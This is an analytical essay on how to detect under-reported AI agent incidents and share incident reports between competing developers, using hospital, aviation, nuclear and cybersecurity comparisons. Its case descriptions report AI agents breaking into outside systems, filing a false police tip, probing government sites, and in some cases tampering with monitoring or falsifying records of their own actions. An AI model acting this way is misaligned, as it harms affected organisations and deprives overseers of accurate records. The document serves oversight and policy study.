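A deadline does not reveal events that nobody noticed or that staff kept to themselves. To estimate how many such events there were, a company or regulator can look for signs in the reports that people are holding back, or compare the reports with a record that the reporters did not write. Comparing records gives much better evidence, but AI developers hold most of the records needed.

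### Signs of candour in the reports

Suppose an AI company's reports double from 60 one year to 120 the next. The split between severe and minor reports helps show whether the company has become more dangerous or its staff more willing to report, because severe events are harder to hide. If 12 reports were severe in each year, and the company hears about nearly all its severe events, the danger probably hasn't changed and staff have started reporting more minor events. If severe reports doubled too, the company has probably become more dangerous. A smaller change in severe reports would mean little, because a company that averages 12 severe events a year will have anywhere from 6 to 18 in most years by chance alone.

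Time to report is also useful if the company splits it into two delays. The delay between noticing an event and reporting it should shorten as people become less afraid to report. The delay between an event and its discovery depends on monitoring, and it can lengthen for a good reason, because a company that starts searching old logs will find old events.

Detail matters more than length, because an AI model can write a long report in seconds. A better sign of candour is how many reports mention a mistake by the writer. The share of reports that lead to a fix shows whether the company uses what it learns. Managers can inflate that share by fixing trivial things, so it is most informative when it covers only severe reports.

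AI companies' public disclosures are slow and lack detail. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that specialises in AI, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. The true median delay is probably longer, because the ledger doesn't yet include recent incidents that will take months to be disclosed.

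Speed and detail also conflict. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers cases where a model departs from its intended goals or limits. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It will publish even when it hasn't fully explained the behaviour, so faster reports may be less complete.

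The number of reports will probably rise too, even if the models' behaviour doesn't change. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes OpenAI describing its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* reports that OpenAI also warned that the first six reports under the framework were not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

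### Two audits of under-reporting

The best-known comparison of incident reports with an independent record comes from American hospitals. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, used an earlier review of the medical records of 780 people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2008. Physicians in that review had identified nearly 300 events in which care had harmed a patient. The inspector general asked the hospitals for any incident reports about those events and found that staff had reported only 14% of them.

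Hospital managers classified the rest. About 60% of all events were of a kind that staff did not see as reportable, and another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Staff therefore recognised about 39% of events as reportable (the 14% they reported plus this 25%) and reported about 36% of those (14/39). If staff had lost all fear of blame and reported everything they recognised, the hospitals would have captured only 39% of events. If staff had recognised every event but been no more willing to report, the hospitals would have captured only 36%.

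Staff had reported 40 of the events in the audit. Hospitals investigated 28 of these and changed a policy or practice after five.

The 14% figure does not mean that staff concealed the other 86% of harmful events. Physicians judged fewer than half of the events preventable, and a nurse could reasonably regard an unavoidable complication as part of the illness and not report it. The reviewers could find only harm that someone had written down, and medical records are a poor source of information about near misses.

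The estimated reporting rate for bird strikes is much higher. Wei and Heim cite 91%, from a 2015 estimate by the wildlife biologist Richard Dolbeer. The US aviation regulator's database receives reports from at least ten systems besides the main one, so someone else may still report a strike that the pilot doesn't. Earlier audits by Dolbeer and others compared the database with airlines' and airports' own strike records, and estimated reporting rates of about 20% in the early 1990s and 39% in 2004–2008. Reporting did improve, but such a large difference is a reason to be cautious about the 91%.

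### Estimating what neither record contains

Analysts can compare two incomplete records to estimate how much is missing, using capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count wild animals. Suppose staff at a company report 40 events in a year. Analysts who have not seen those reports search the company's logs and find 50 events, 20 of which staff had also reported.

The search found 20 of the 40 reported events, or half. If it also found half of all events, then the 50 it found are half the total:

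total = (staff reports × log findings) / events in both = (40 × 50) / 20 = 100

Together the two sources contained 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different events, which leaves an estimated 30 that were in neither. With numbers this small, the total could be anywhere from roughly 75 to 120 because of chance.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the search is equally likely to find an event whether or not staff reported it. This is often false. If an agent crashes a server, engineers will probably notice and the logs will probably show it, but a less visible event may be missed by both staff and the search. Suppose another 200 events left no trace in the logs and no engineer saw them. The 40, 50 and 20 would stay the same, and the company would still estimate 100 events when there had been 300.

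So the estimate is too low when both sources tend to find the same events, and too high when each tends to find what the other misses. For example, engineers might not bother to report events that a monitor has already flagged. If that cut the overlap from 20 to 10, the estimate would double to 200. An AI company should usually treat its estimate as a minimum, because an agent that tampers with its monitoring may hide its actions from both the logs and the staff.

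The same method gives a rough check on the bird-strike figure. Wei and Heim report that 7% of the reports in the regulator's database came from air traffic staff, who also added information to another 7% from other sources. Out of every 100 strikes in the database, other sources therefore reported 93, air traffic staff reported 14, and both reported seven. That implies 93 × 14 / 7 = 186 strikes in total and a reporting rate of about 54%. Air traffic staff may file mainly when they think nobody else will, which would make the overlap too small and this rate too low. The 54% is therefore no more reliable than the 91%, but it suggests that even bird strikes can often go unreported.

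A company can partly avoid the independence problem by staging events. If testers stage 50 boundary crossings without warning the monitoring team, and the team catches 40, it catches about 80% of events like those. If it also caught 60 real crossings, about 75 probably occurred. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the federal practices of October 2026 recommend something similar, in which people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors. However, testers can stage only the failures they have thought of.

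### Who holds the other record

Aviation has records that the person reporting can't control. Air traffic services keep radar data, and software can flag two aircraft that come too close whether or not the pilots or controllers report it. Many airlines also use flight-data monitoring, which means they download data from their aircraft and search them for events such as an approach flown too fast. The airline owns these data, so they are better for finding events that pilots didn't report than events that the airline itself didn't report.

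Like flight data, a developer's logs can reveal an event that an engineer kept quiet about, but the company decides what to record and who may look. Outsiders have no independent source of data comparable to radar in aviation. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter whether anyone had collected network logs from its test environments and who was responsible for reading them. The letter also repeated an unanswered question from August about whether anyone at Anthropic or its outside testing company, Irregular, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. Members of Congress can't compare a company's reports with its logs if they don't know whether the logs exist.

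Developers also miss events in records they already hold. Anthropic used AI agents to help search 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that staff found these in August, while gathering files for the evaluator METR, and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. People interviewed by Reuters said that simultaneous tests at OpenAI sometimes produced more data than the company's monitoring could handle. OpenAI disputed parts of the Reuters story, according to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?*

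### How long the 2026 disclosures took

The table gives dates for six cases, including the three described here. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Other OpenAI agents wrote messages on a German wiki. Broadband Breakfast's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that on 28 September the research lab Transluce reported failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives.

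| Case | Date of event | Who noticed first | When the affected party learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From mid-May | Unclear; OpenAI reportedly knew weeks before publication | Unclear | Around early September, from outside researchers |
| State Department forms | May and August | Anthropic, in late September | Late September or early October | October, from Anthropic |
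| Canadian archives | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, by 28 September | 28 September | 28 September, from Transluce |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Email on 10 September, read on 11 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | It noticed the breach itself; OpenAI made contact around 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
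| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, from police and Anthropic |

The Hugging Face dates come mostly from Reuters interviews, republished in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The Philadelphia dates come from a police statement quoted in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The Australian dates are the best documented. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out their contents hour by hour.

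TechRadar reports that the Philadelphia tip went undetected for 72 days, which matches the police statement. Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police, so they learned of the tip after 81 days, not 72.

The other figure, that OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach, is one day too long, apparently because it combines an American date with an Australian one. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June to 10 September. The tabled documents put the breach at 4–5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, when it was still 9 September in the United States. Either country's dates give 83 days. By coincidence, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email 84 days after the breach. An Associated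 Press story published by KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), dates the breach to 18 July, probably by mistake for 18 June.

How the delay divides between detection and notification matters much more than the one-day error. OpenAI took at most 54 days to notice the Australian Medicare breach, then at least 29 more to send the email. In Philadelphia, detection took 72 days and notification another nine. Under a duty to tell the affected party within 72 hours of detection, Philadelphia would have heard only six days earlier, and Australia at least 26 days earlier.

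OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident because it considered the behaviour similar to cases it had already shared, according to its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Better monitoring would not have changed that decision. The company's new framework sets no fixed deadline for publishing complex cases, including those that affect outsiders, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

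A developer's warning can take time to reach anyone who can act on it. OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Developers and government agencies could shorten the delay by agreeing on a named contact in advance.

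The number of such events is still unclear. Besides the roughly 30 accounts that developers disclosed from July to October 2026, the TechRadar article gives a total of "most likely over 80", based on its author's own tally of company reports and documented instances. Dividing 30 by 80 would not give the share of events that developers disclosed, because the article does not list the 80 cases and one disclosed account can cover many instances, as with Anthropic's 20 visa applications. Manifold's total of 59 covers a longer period and uses a different definition.

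### Keeping logs long enough

The same author warns that companies typically keep security logs for only 90 days, and the dates in the table suggest he is right to worry. If Services Australia had kept its logs for only that long, then when OpenAI's email arrived it would have had seven days before they expired, and only two when it confirmed the vulnerability. The Philadelphia police would have had nine days. The Canadian archives' logs would have expired weeks before Transluce reported the attempts.

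Original logs matter more for AI than for ordinary software because, as ExecutiveGov notes, investigators may be unable to reproduce an event. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve. But records of prompts, outputs and tool use may contain sensitive information, as participants in NIST's workshop pointed out, according to MeriTalk.

A sensible compromise would be to keep full transcripts for a limited time and a much thinner record for several years. The thin record would contain only the time of each run, the model version and the outside systems the run contacted. In September, it would have shown which run had visited the Philadelphia police site in July, but not what the model had written. The federal practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, according to Hoefer. Such logs matter because some agents have tried to falsify the records of their own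 actions.

### Tracing agents to their developers

A website's log is independent of the developer, but it may not show whose agent visited. Transluce could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although they were consistent with activity Transluce had attributed to the company's agents. Until someone identifies the developer, the site owner doesn't know whom to ask for an explanation, and the developer can truthfully say that nobody has complained.

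GovAI recommends more reliable attribution. The federal practices advise developers to route any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway. That gateway could also attach a signed label to each request, identifying the developer and the run. An agent could not remove the label, because the gateway would add it after the request left the agent's control. An agent might still avoid the gateway altogether, as one that escapes its test environment may do, so labels would work best for agents whose developers had deliberately given them internet access, such as the Philadelphia model.

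### What outsiders can add

The federal practices advise companies to have independent auditors assess how well they monitor agents and detect incidents. An auditor who only reads a random sample of runs will learn little about rare events. If she reads 3,000 runs and finds no crossings, she can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, so a million runs could still include nearly 1,000 crossings. Auditors therefore need to choose which runs to read, starting with the most suspicious, and to stage crossings themselves. If the developer selects the transcripts, auditors can check its explanations but not whether it left anything out.

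Organisations affected by an agent are less likely to notice an event themselves than to confirm it once they have been told. The Australian government ordered an inquiry into why its systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Once OpenAI had described the activity, Services Australia searched its logs to check that the agent had done nothing else. After meeting Anthropic, the Philadelphia police found the false tip in their website's records and in a spam folder, as Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports. If Anthropic had described the tip inaccurately, the police could have found out.

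Affected organisations and independent researchers could also supply the second list that capture-recapture requires. According to ITPro, Reuters reported that six independent investigators traced OpenAI agents to ten further websites that the agents had used to exchange messages. If site owners and researchers confirmed 40 events involving one developer's agents, and the developer had already reported ten of them to the authorities, its estimated reporting rate would be about 25%. The true rate would probably be lower, because the events outsiders notice are also those the developer is most likely to find and least able to keep quiet.

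## Sharing reports between competing companies

A developer's competitors could learn the most from its incident reports, because they run similar agents in similar tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real systems. In a comment on Accascina's article at CircleID, Justin Philip Flores writes that Anthropic had not been looking at those records before. He contrasts this with an earlier escape at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, where a firewall flagged the activity and the training team eventually traced it to its own agent. Alibaba's researchers mentioned the episode only as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the press took months to notice it.

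OpenAI's disclosure therefore helped a direct rival, and OpenAI gained nothing from that.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each have one incident to report. In invented units, each gains 5 from reading the other's report, because it can fix the same fault before it causes an accident. Each loses 3 from sharing its own, because the rival learns about its methods and weaknesses. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

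| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **A stays silent** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 5 by staying silent and 2 by sharing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and −3 by sharing. A is better off staying silent in both cases, and the same is true for B, so they each end up with 0 when they could have had 2 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

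An exchange can change the incentives by showing reports only to members that contribute. If B shares, A now gets 2 by sharing and 0 by staying silent, so neither company has a reason to stop sharing. But mutual silence is also stable, because a company that shares alone may lose 3 and get nothing back. If A thinks B will share with probability *p*, sharing is worth 5*p* − 3 to A, which is positive only when *p* is above 60%. The exchange can remove this risk by holding both companies' reports until it has received both.

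Companies can undermine the rule by sending empty reports. A would lose almost nothing by writing that an agent "behaved unexpectedly" and that engineers fixed the problem, and it would still gain 5 from B's honest report. This brings back the original game, except that companies send empty reports instead of staying silent. Suppose analysts screen each report first and refuse access to a company that sends an empty one. If they catch a fraction *d* of empty reports, sending one is worth 5 × (1 − *d*), compared with 2 for an honest report. Analysts therefore have to catch more than 60% of empty reports to make honest reporting worth more.

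They can catch fewer if members expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, and the exchange permanently expels anyone it catches, even if it catches them only after the reports have gone out. An honest member can expect a total of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. A member that always sends empty reports can expect

5 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *d*))

which falls below 20 once *d* is above about 17%. But if the chance of another round is only 50%, an honest member can expect 4 in total, while a cheat collects 5 immediately. Expulsion then deters nobody, however good the analysts are.

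The game also changes if an accident at one company hurts both, because A then gains by helping B prevent accidents. If giving that help is worth 4 to A, sharing a report earns A 4 − 3 = 1 even when B shares nothing, so A should share whether or not B does.

### Nuclear operators

American nuclear operators are close to this last situation. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio stuck open, and operators who misread the signs cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered. Nobody made sure the lesson reached the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where much the same sequence led to a partial meltdown in March 1979. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect its members.

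In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works. Every American nuclear plant operator belongs. INPO collects event reports from the plants, picks out the important ones and sends the lessons to all members. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies inspects each plant, and INPO rates it. The public never sees the ratings, but the companies' chief executives hear about one another's performance at a private annual meeting.

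Poor performance also costs money. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Under federal law, if damages from an accident exceed the operator's own liability insurance, all the other operators have to contribute, and each can owe more than $150 million per reactor. An operator can't easily get away with uninformative reports, because its peers will visit the plant, and it has a financial interest in every other plant's safety.

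INPO still needed the backing of a regulator. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987, after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its plans for reform were inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left. American plants did become more reliable after 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from INPO.

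INPO continued to operate after some of its members began to compete. In 1979 most were local monopolies with regulated prices, but from the late 1990s, owners sold or transferred nearly half of US reactors to companies that compete in wholesale electricity markets. Catherine Hausman, an economist, found in a 2014 study that safety at those plants did not get worse and that some measures improved. So competition doesn't have to end sharing, but a nuclear operator has less to hide than an AI developer, because all plants sell the same electricity and a report about a stuck valve won't help another company make a better product.

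### Airlines and cybersecurity centres

Airlines compete more directly, and they still pool their safety data. Since 2007 the FAA has run the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which combines flight data and employee reports from dozens of airlines. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and removes the airlines' names. An airline can compare its rate of, say, badly flown approaches with the average for all members, but it can't look up a rival's rate. The FAA has agreed not to use the data for punishment.

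Aircraft record much of this information automatically, so an airline can't easily join without contributing data. Sharing the data also reveals few secrets, since competing airlines fly the same models of aircraft to the same airports. Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than others, because a crash can frighten people away from flying in general.

In cybersecurity, a 1998 presidential directive encouraged American industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, and the banks opened theirs in 1999. Members can report attacks anonymously, and each report has a label showing how far recipients may pass it on. A bank that reads about a fraudulent email campaign against a competitor learns mostly about the attackers, so the competitor loses little by sharing the report.

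Even so, many organisations read shared reports without contributing any. The Department of Homeland Security set up a free service for exchanging technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses that hackers use. The trade publication Nextgov reported in 2018 that about 190 organisations outside the federal government received this information and only six contributed any. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the amount of information shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing. The service gave everyone the same information whether or not they contributed, and the low number of contributors is roughly what the two-company game predicts. Some recipients may also have had nothing to report, or too few staff to prepare reports.

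In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), the economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled companies that share information to defend themselves against hackers. In their model, sharing lets each company reach a given level of security at a lower cost, so each spends less. Total security can rise or fall, depending on how much the shared information is worth. Without a further incentive, each company would rather read the others' reports than contribute its own.

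Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, companies that share more also spend more on security. Sharing is more valuable when the companies' products are close substitutes, because better security attracts customers and softens price competition, which matters most to close rivals. Larger companies also gain more from sharing.

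This second model probably doesn't fit AI well. If it did, the leading developers would have more to gain from sharing than nuclear operators do. But both models concern information about attacks by outsiders, whereas a report about an AI agent may help a rival build a better agent. Both are also theories about what self-interested companies would do, and neither paper includes measurements of what members of a real exchange contributed.

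### Which conditions AI developers meet

AI developers share some of the damage from one another's accidents. On 21 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, the leaders of the European Union and 20 countries called for international oversight of frontier models, and 11 more countries later endorsed the call, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* (2026). Any resulting rules will probably apply to developers in general, including those that had nothing to disclose. But an accident can also bring a rival more business, because a bank that drops one developer after an incident will probably hire another. And unlike nuclear operators, AI developers don't have to pay for one another's accidents.

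Secrecy is a bigger problem in AI than in the other industries because the most useful report about an agent would show what it was capable of, how the company had trained it and how the test worked. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes Justin Boitano, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, comparing the software that runs an agent and records its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison holds for the evidence collected, but an agent's records may describe a model that the company hasn't released, whereas a flight recorder shows how a crew handled an aircraft that any airline can buy.

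Developers could get around this by letting outside analysts read the records on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. METR's investigation at OpenAI shows that an outside group can publish a detailed account of what agents did. Rivals could also look for each other's faults, so that neither would have to volunteer its own. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating an agreement under which each would test the other's commercial models and keep none of the data, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. But an agreement limited to commercial models would not reveal failures during training or internal tests, where this year's known cases happened.

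With only a few leading developers, it is easier for them to notice when one contributes nothing. But their expectations about the future may undermine an exchange. Executives who think the next two years will decide the AI race have little reason to value sharing after that, so the threat of expulsion won't worry them much.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading developers already have one exchange. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, and in March 2025 its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Six of them have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's own brief, the information must fall into one of three categories:

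- vulnerabilities, such as a way to get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as a group that is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or to act autonomously

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting attacks or designing tests. This limit addresses the loss of 3 in the game, because a company that reads about a rival's model isn't supposed to use the information to improve its own product. But the limit is hard to enforce, since an engineer can't forget an idea when she moves on to other work.

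The agreement seems better suited to reporting attacks by outsiders than a company's own mistakes. A developer that discovers a new trick for defeating safeguards has little to be embarrassed about, and the others will want to know. A mistake such as leaving a test machine connected to the internet doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. A developer could report what the agent did under "capabilities of concern" and leave out the human error that made it possible.

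The Forum thinks formal incident reporting should not cover every near miss and that voluntary sharing generally suits minor events and warning signs better. It also warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange triggers a legal duty to report. That concern is fair, but leaving near misses to voluntary sharing assumes that companies will share them, and the cybersecurity figures give reason to doubt that.

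The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples or numbers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, wrote in late 2025 that it was unclear how the companies had put the agreement into practice. It also found no public evidence that xAI, Elon Musk's company, shared incident information with other developers. An annual count of reports from each member would show whether some members only read other members' reports, without revealing technical secrets. The Forum plans to admit more developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

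### The SAFE proposal

The second scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is more ambitious but exists only as a draft. On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia and about two dozen other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes openly available security tools for AI. A week later the alliance had over 120 members and proposed SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

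Members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits somebody else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator has begun to suspect that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Axios quotes a sensible rule from the draft: "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would therefore still have to report an event if its agent mistook the target for part of a simulation.

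These events clearly include the Hugging Face breach. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications may not count, because both agents used forms open to the public. The third kind of duty begins when a company discovers an event, which gives companies a reason not to look too closely.

Under the draft, a member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. The member would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. It would also have to preserve evidence, including the agent's instructions and a record of the tools it used. SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend remedies.

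| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six large developers in the pilot | More than 120 organisations in the alliance, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI |
| Recipient | Other member companies | A neutral exchange, with governments as observers |
| Deadlines | None published | Four business days, then 30 and 90 days |
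| Near misses | Voluntary | Members must report certain kinds |
| Publication | Not required | Preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate |
| Status | In use since 2025 | Draft open for comment |

Reports of near misses may be the most valuable part of the scheme. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that break-ins make the news anyway, but nobody publishes accounts of agents that probe a boundary and fail. He adds that existing systems for reporting software flaws don't suit agents, because there is often no faulty code to repair.

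Near misses are also the easiest events to keep quiet about, and SAFE offers little to a company that reports one, since the draft provides no formal safe harbour. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. This may be true of security teams, which have exchanged information about hackers for decades, but it is less likely when a company would have to report hacking by its own agent.

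The absence of four leading developers matters more than the number of members. Most of the alliance's members use or supply AI systems rather than train the most capable models, so a developer such as OpenAI might give much more than it got back. If it gained 2 from the other members' reports and lost 3 by sharing its own, it would stay out even if only contributors could see the reports. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy was asked in October why OpenAI was not a member. He said that hundreds of companies were still waiting for approval, which leaves it unclear whether OpenAI had applied. He also acknowledged that some companies would ask whether sharing was in their interest.

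In early September the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments. On 1 December Nvidia announced tools it had built with Microsoft and other alliance partners for assessing AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. There was still no public sign that SAFE had started taking reports.

### Who should run the exchange

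The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares the scheme to NASA's reporting system for aviation. Accascina, the pilot and former United Nations official, points out that the draft has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the reports. The Linux Foundation, which now manages the alliance, is a non-profit, but companies fund it. Companies would also make up most of the exchange, and governments could only observe.

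Accascina worries that whoever runs the exchange will decide what counts as an incident and which lessons the public hears about. He compares the exchange to the body that coordinates internet addresses. The United States gave that job to a private organisation in 1998, and it took until 2016 to settle the organisation's international standing. He would let public institutions such as the OECD help define the categories and distribute the lessons, but without a veto or access to confidential reports, and he doesn't want governments to take over SAFE.

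There is a reasonable case for industry control. Companies have the engineers who understand the failures, and they can move quickly, as Accascina accepts. They will also speak more freely to a body that can't pass their reports to a regulator. INPO is an industry body too, and its members accept inspections by their rivals. But INPO is backed by a regulator that can close a plant and an insurer that can raise the premium. SAFE has neither, so its only real sanction would be to exclude a member. A public intermediary such as NASA would not fix this lack of sanctions by itself, because it can't make anyone report either.

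Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a third body that might have more authority. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). FINRA is a private body that can fine American stockbrokers or expel them from the business, but it works under a federal regulator. The new body would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents and approve auditors, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The companies turned to self-regulation after a plan for a joint body with the government stalled.

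OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has written that industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. The history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) supports this view. If no regulator backs the new body, a member that dislikes its rules can leave.

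### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. This is a weak reason to withhold an incident report, though companies sometimes cite it as a reason not to share. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts such information with prices, output, customers, costs and business plans, which competitors should not exchange.

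Agreements to slow AI development carry much more antitrust risk than agreements to share incident reports. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers in September to pace their work, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warned that a court could treat such a commitment as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Much of the public argument about antitrust and AI concerns this kind of agreement. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller companies share his concern that a waiver would strengthen the largest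 developers.

Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrower antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that it was already in the bill. Lehane said that OpenAI needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

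An exemption would reassure cautious lawyers, but developers can share most incident reports without one if they leave out commercial details. For example, a developer can report that its agent got out because the test machine was connected, but should leave out that it will delay its new model until March as a result, since that tells competitors about a launch date. The Forum's third category is harder to classify as safety or commercial information, because a description of what a new model can do is useful to a competitor's product team as well as its safety team. Mondaq also notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination over capabilities. A developer in doubt could ask the Justice Department to review a proposed arrangement in advance.

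Letting only contributors see the reports creates a different antitrust risk. If members learn how to prevent serious failures and a small competitor can't join, the exchange may look like a way to keep that competitor out of the market. Mondaq advises companies to consider this risk when they design a collaboration. An exchange could reduce it by admitting any developer that contributes honestly and by charging small companies less.

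### Shareholders

Going public makes sharing riskier for a company in some ways. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, a leak about an incident can cut its market value within minutes. Its lawyers will also want to compare each confidential report with what the company has told investors. A frank report that calls an event serious would be awkward if the company has decided that the event is not material. The deadline for telling investors starts only once a company decides that an incident is material, so its confidential report to SAFE could easily come first.

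Recipients of such a report would have important information that the market did not, and securities law would bar them from trading on it. This is a realistic risk because Amazon and Google belong to the Forum and both bought large stakes in Anthropic before it went public. A report-sharing arrangement would need written promises of confidentiality and would have to keep such reports from anyone who manages those investments.

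A stock market listing can also make a company more willing to share reports, because once it has told investors about an incident, it loses less by giving other developers the technical details.

### Reports confidential, lessons public

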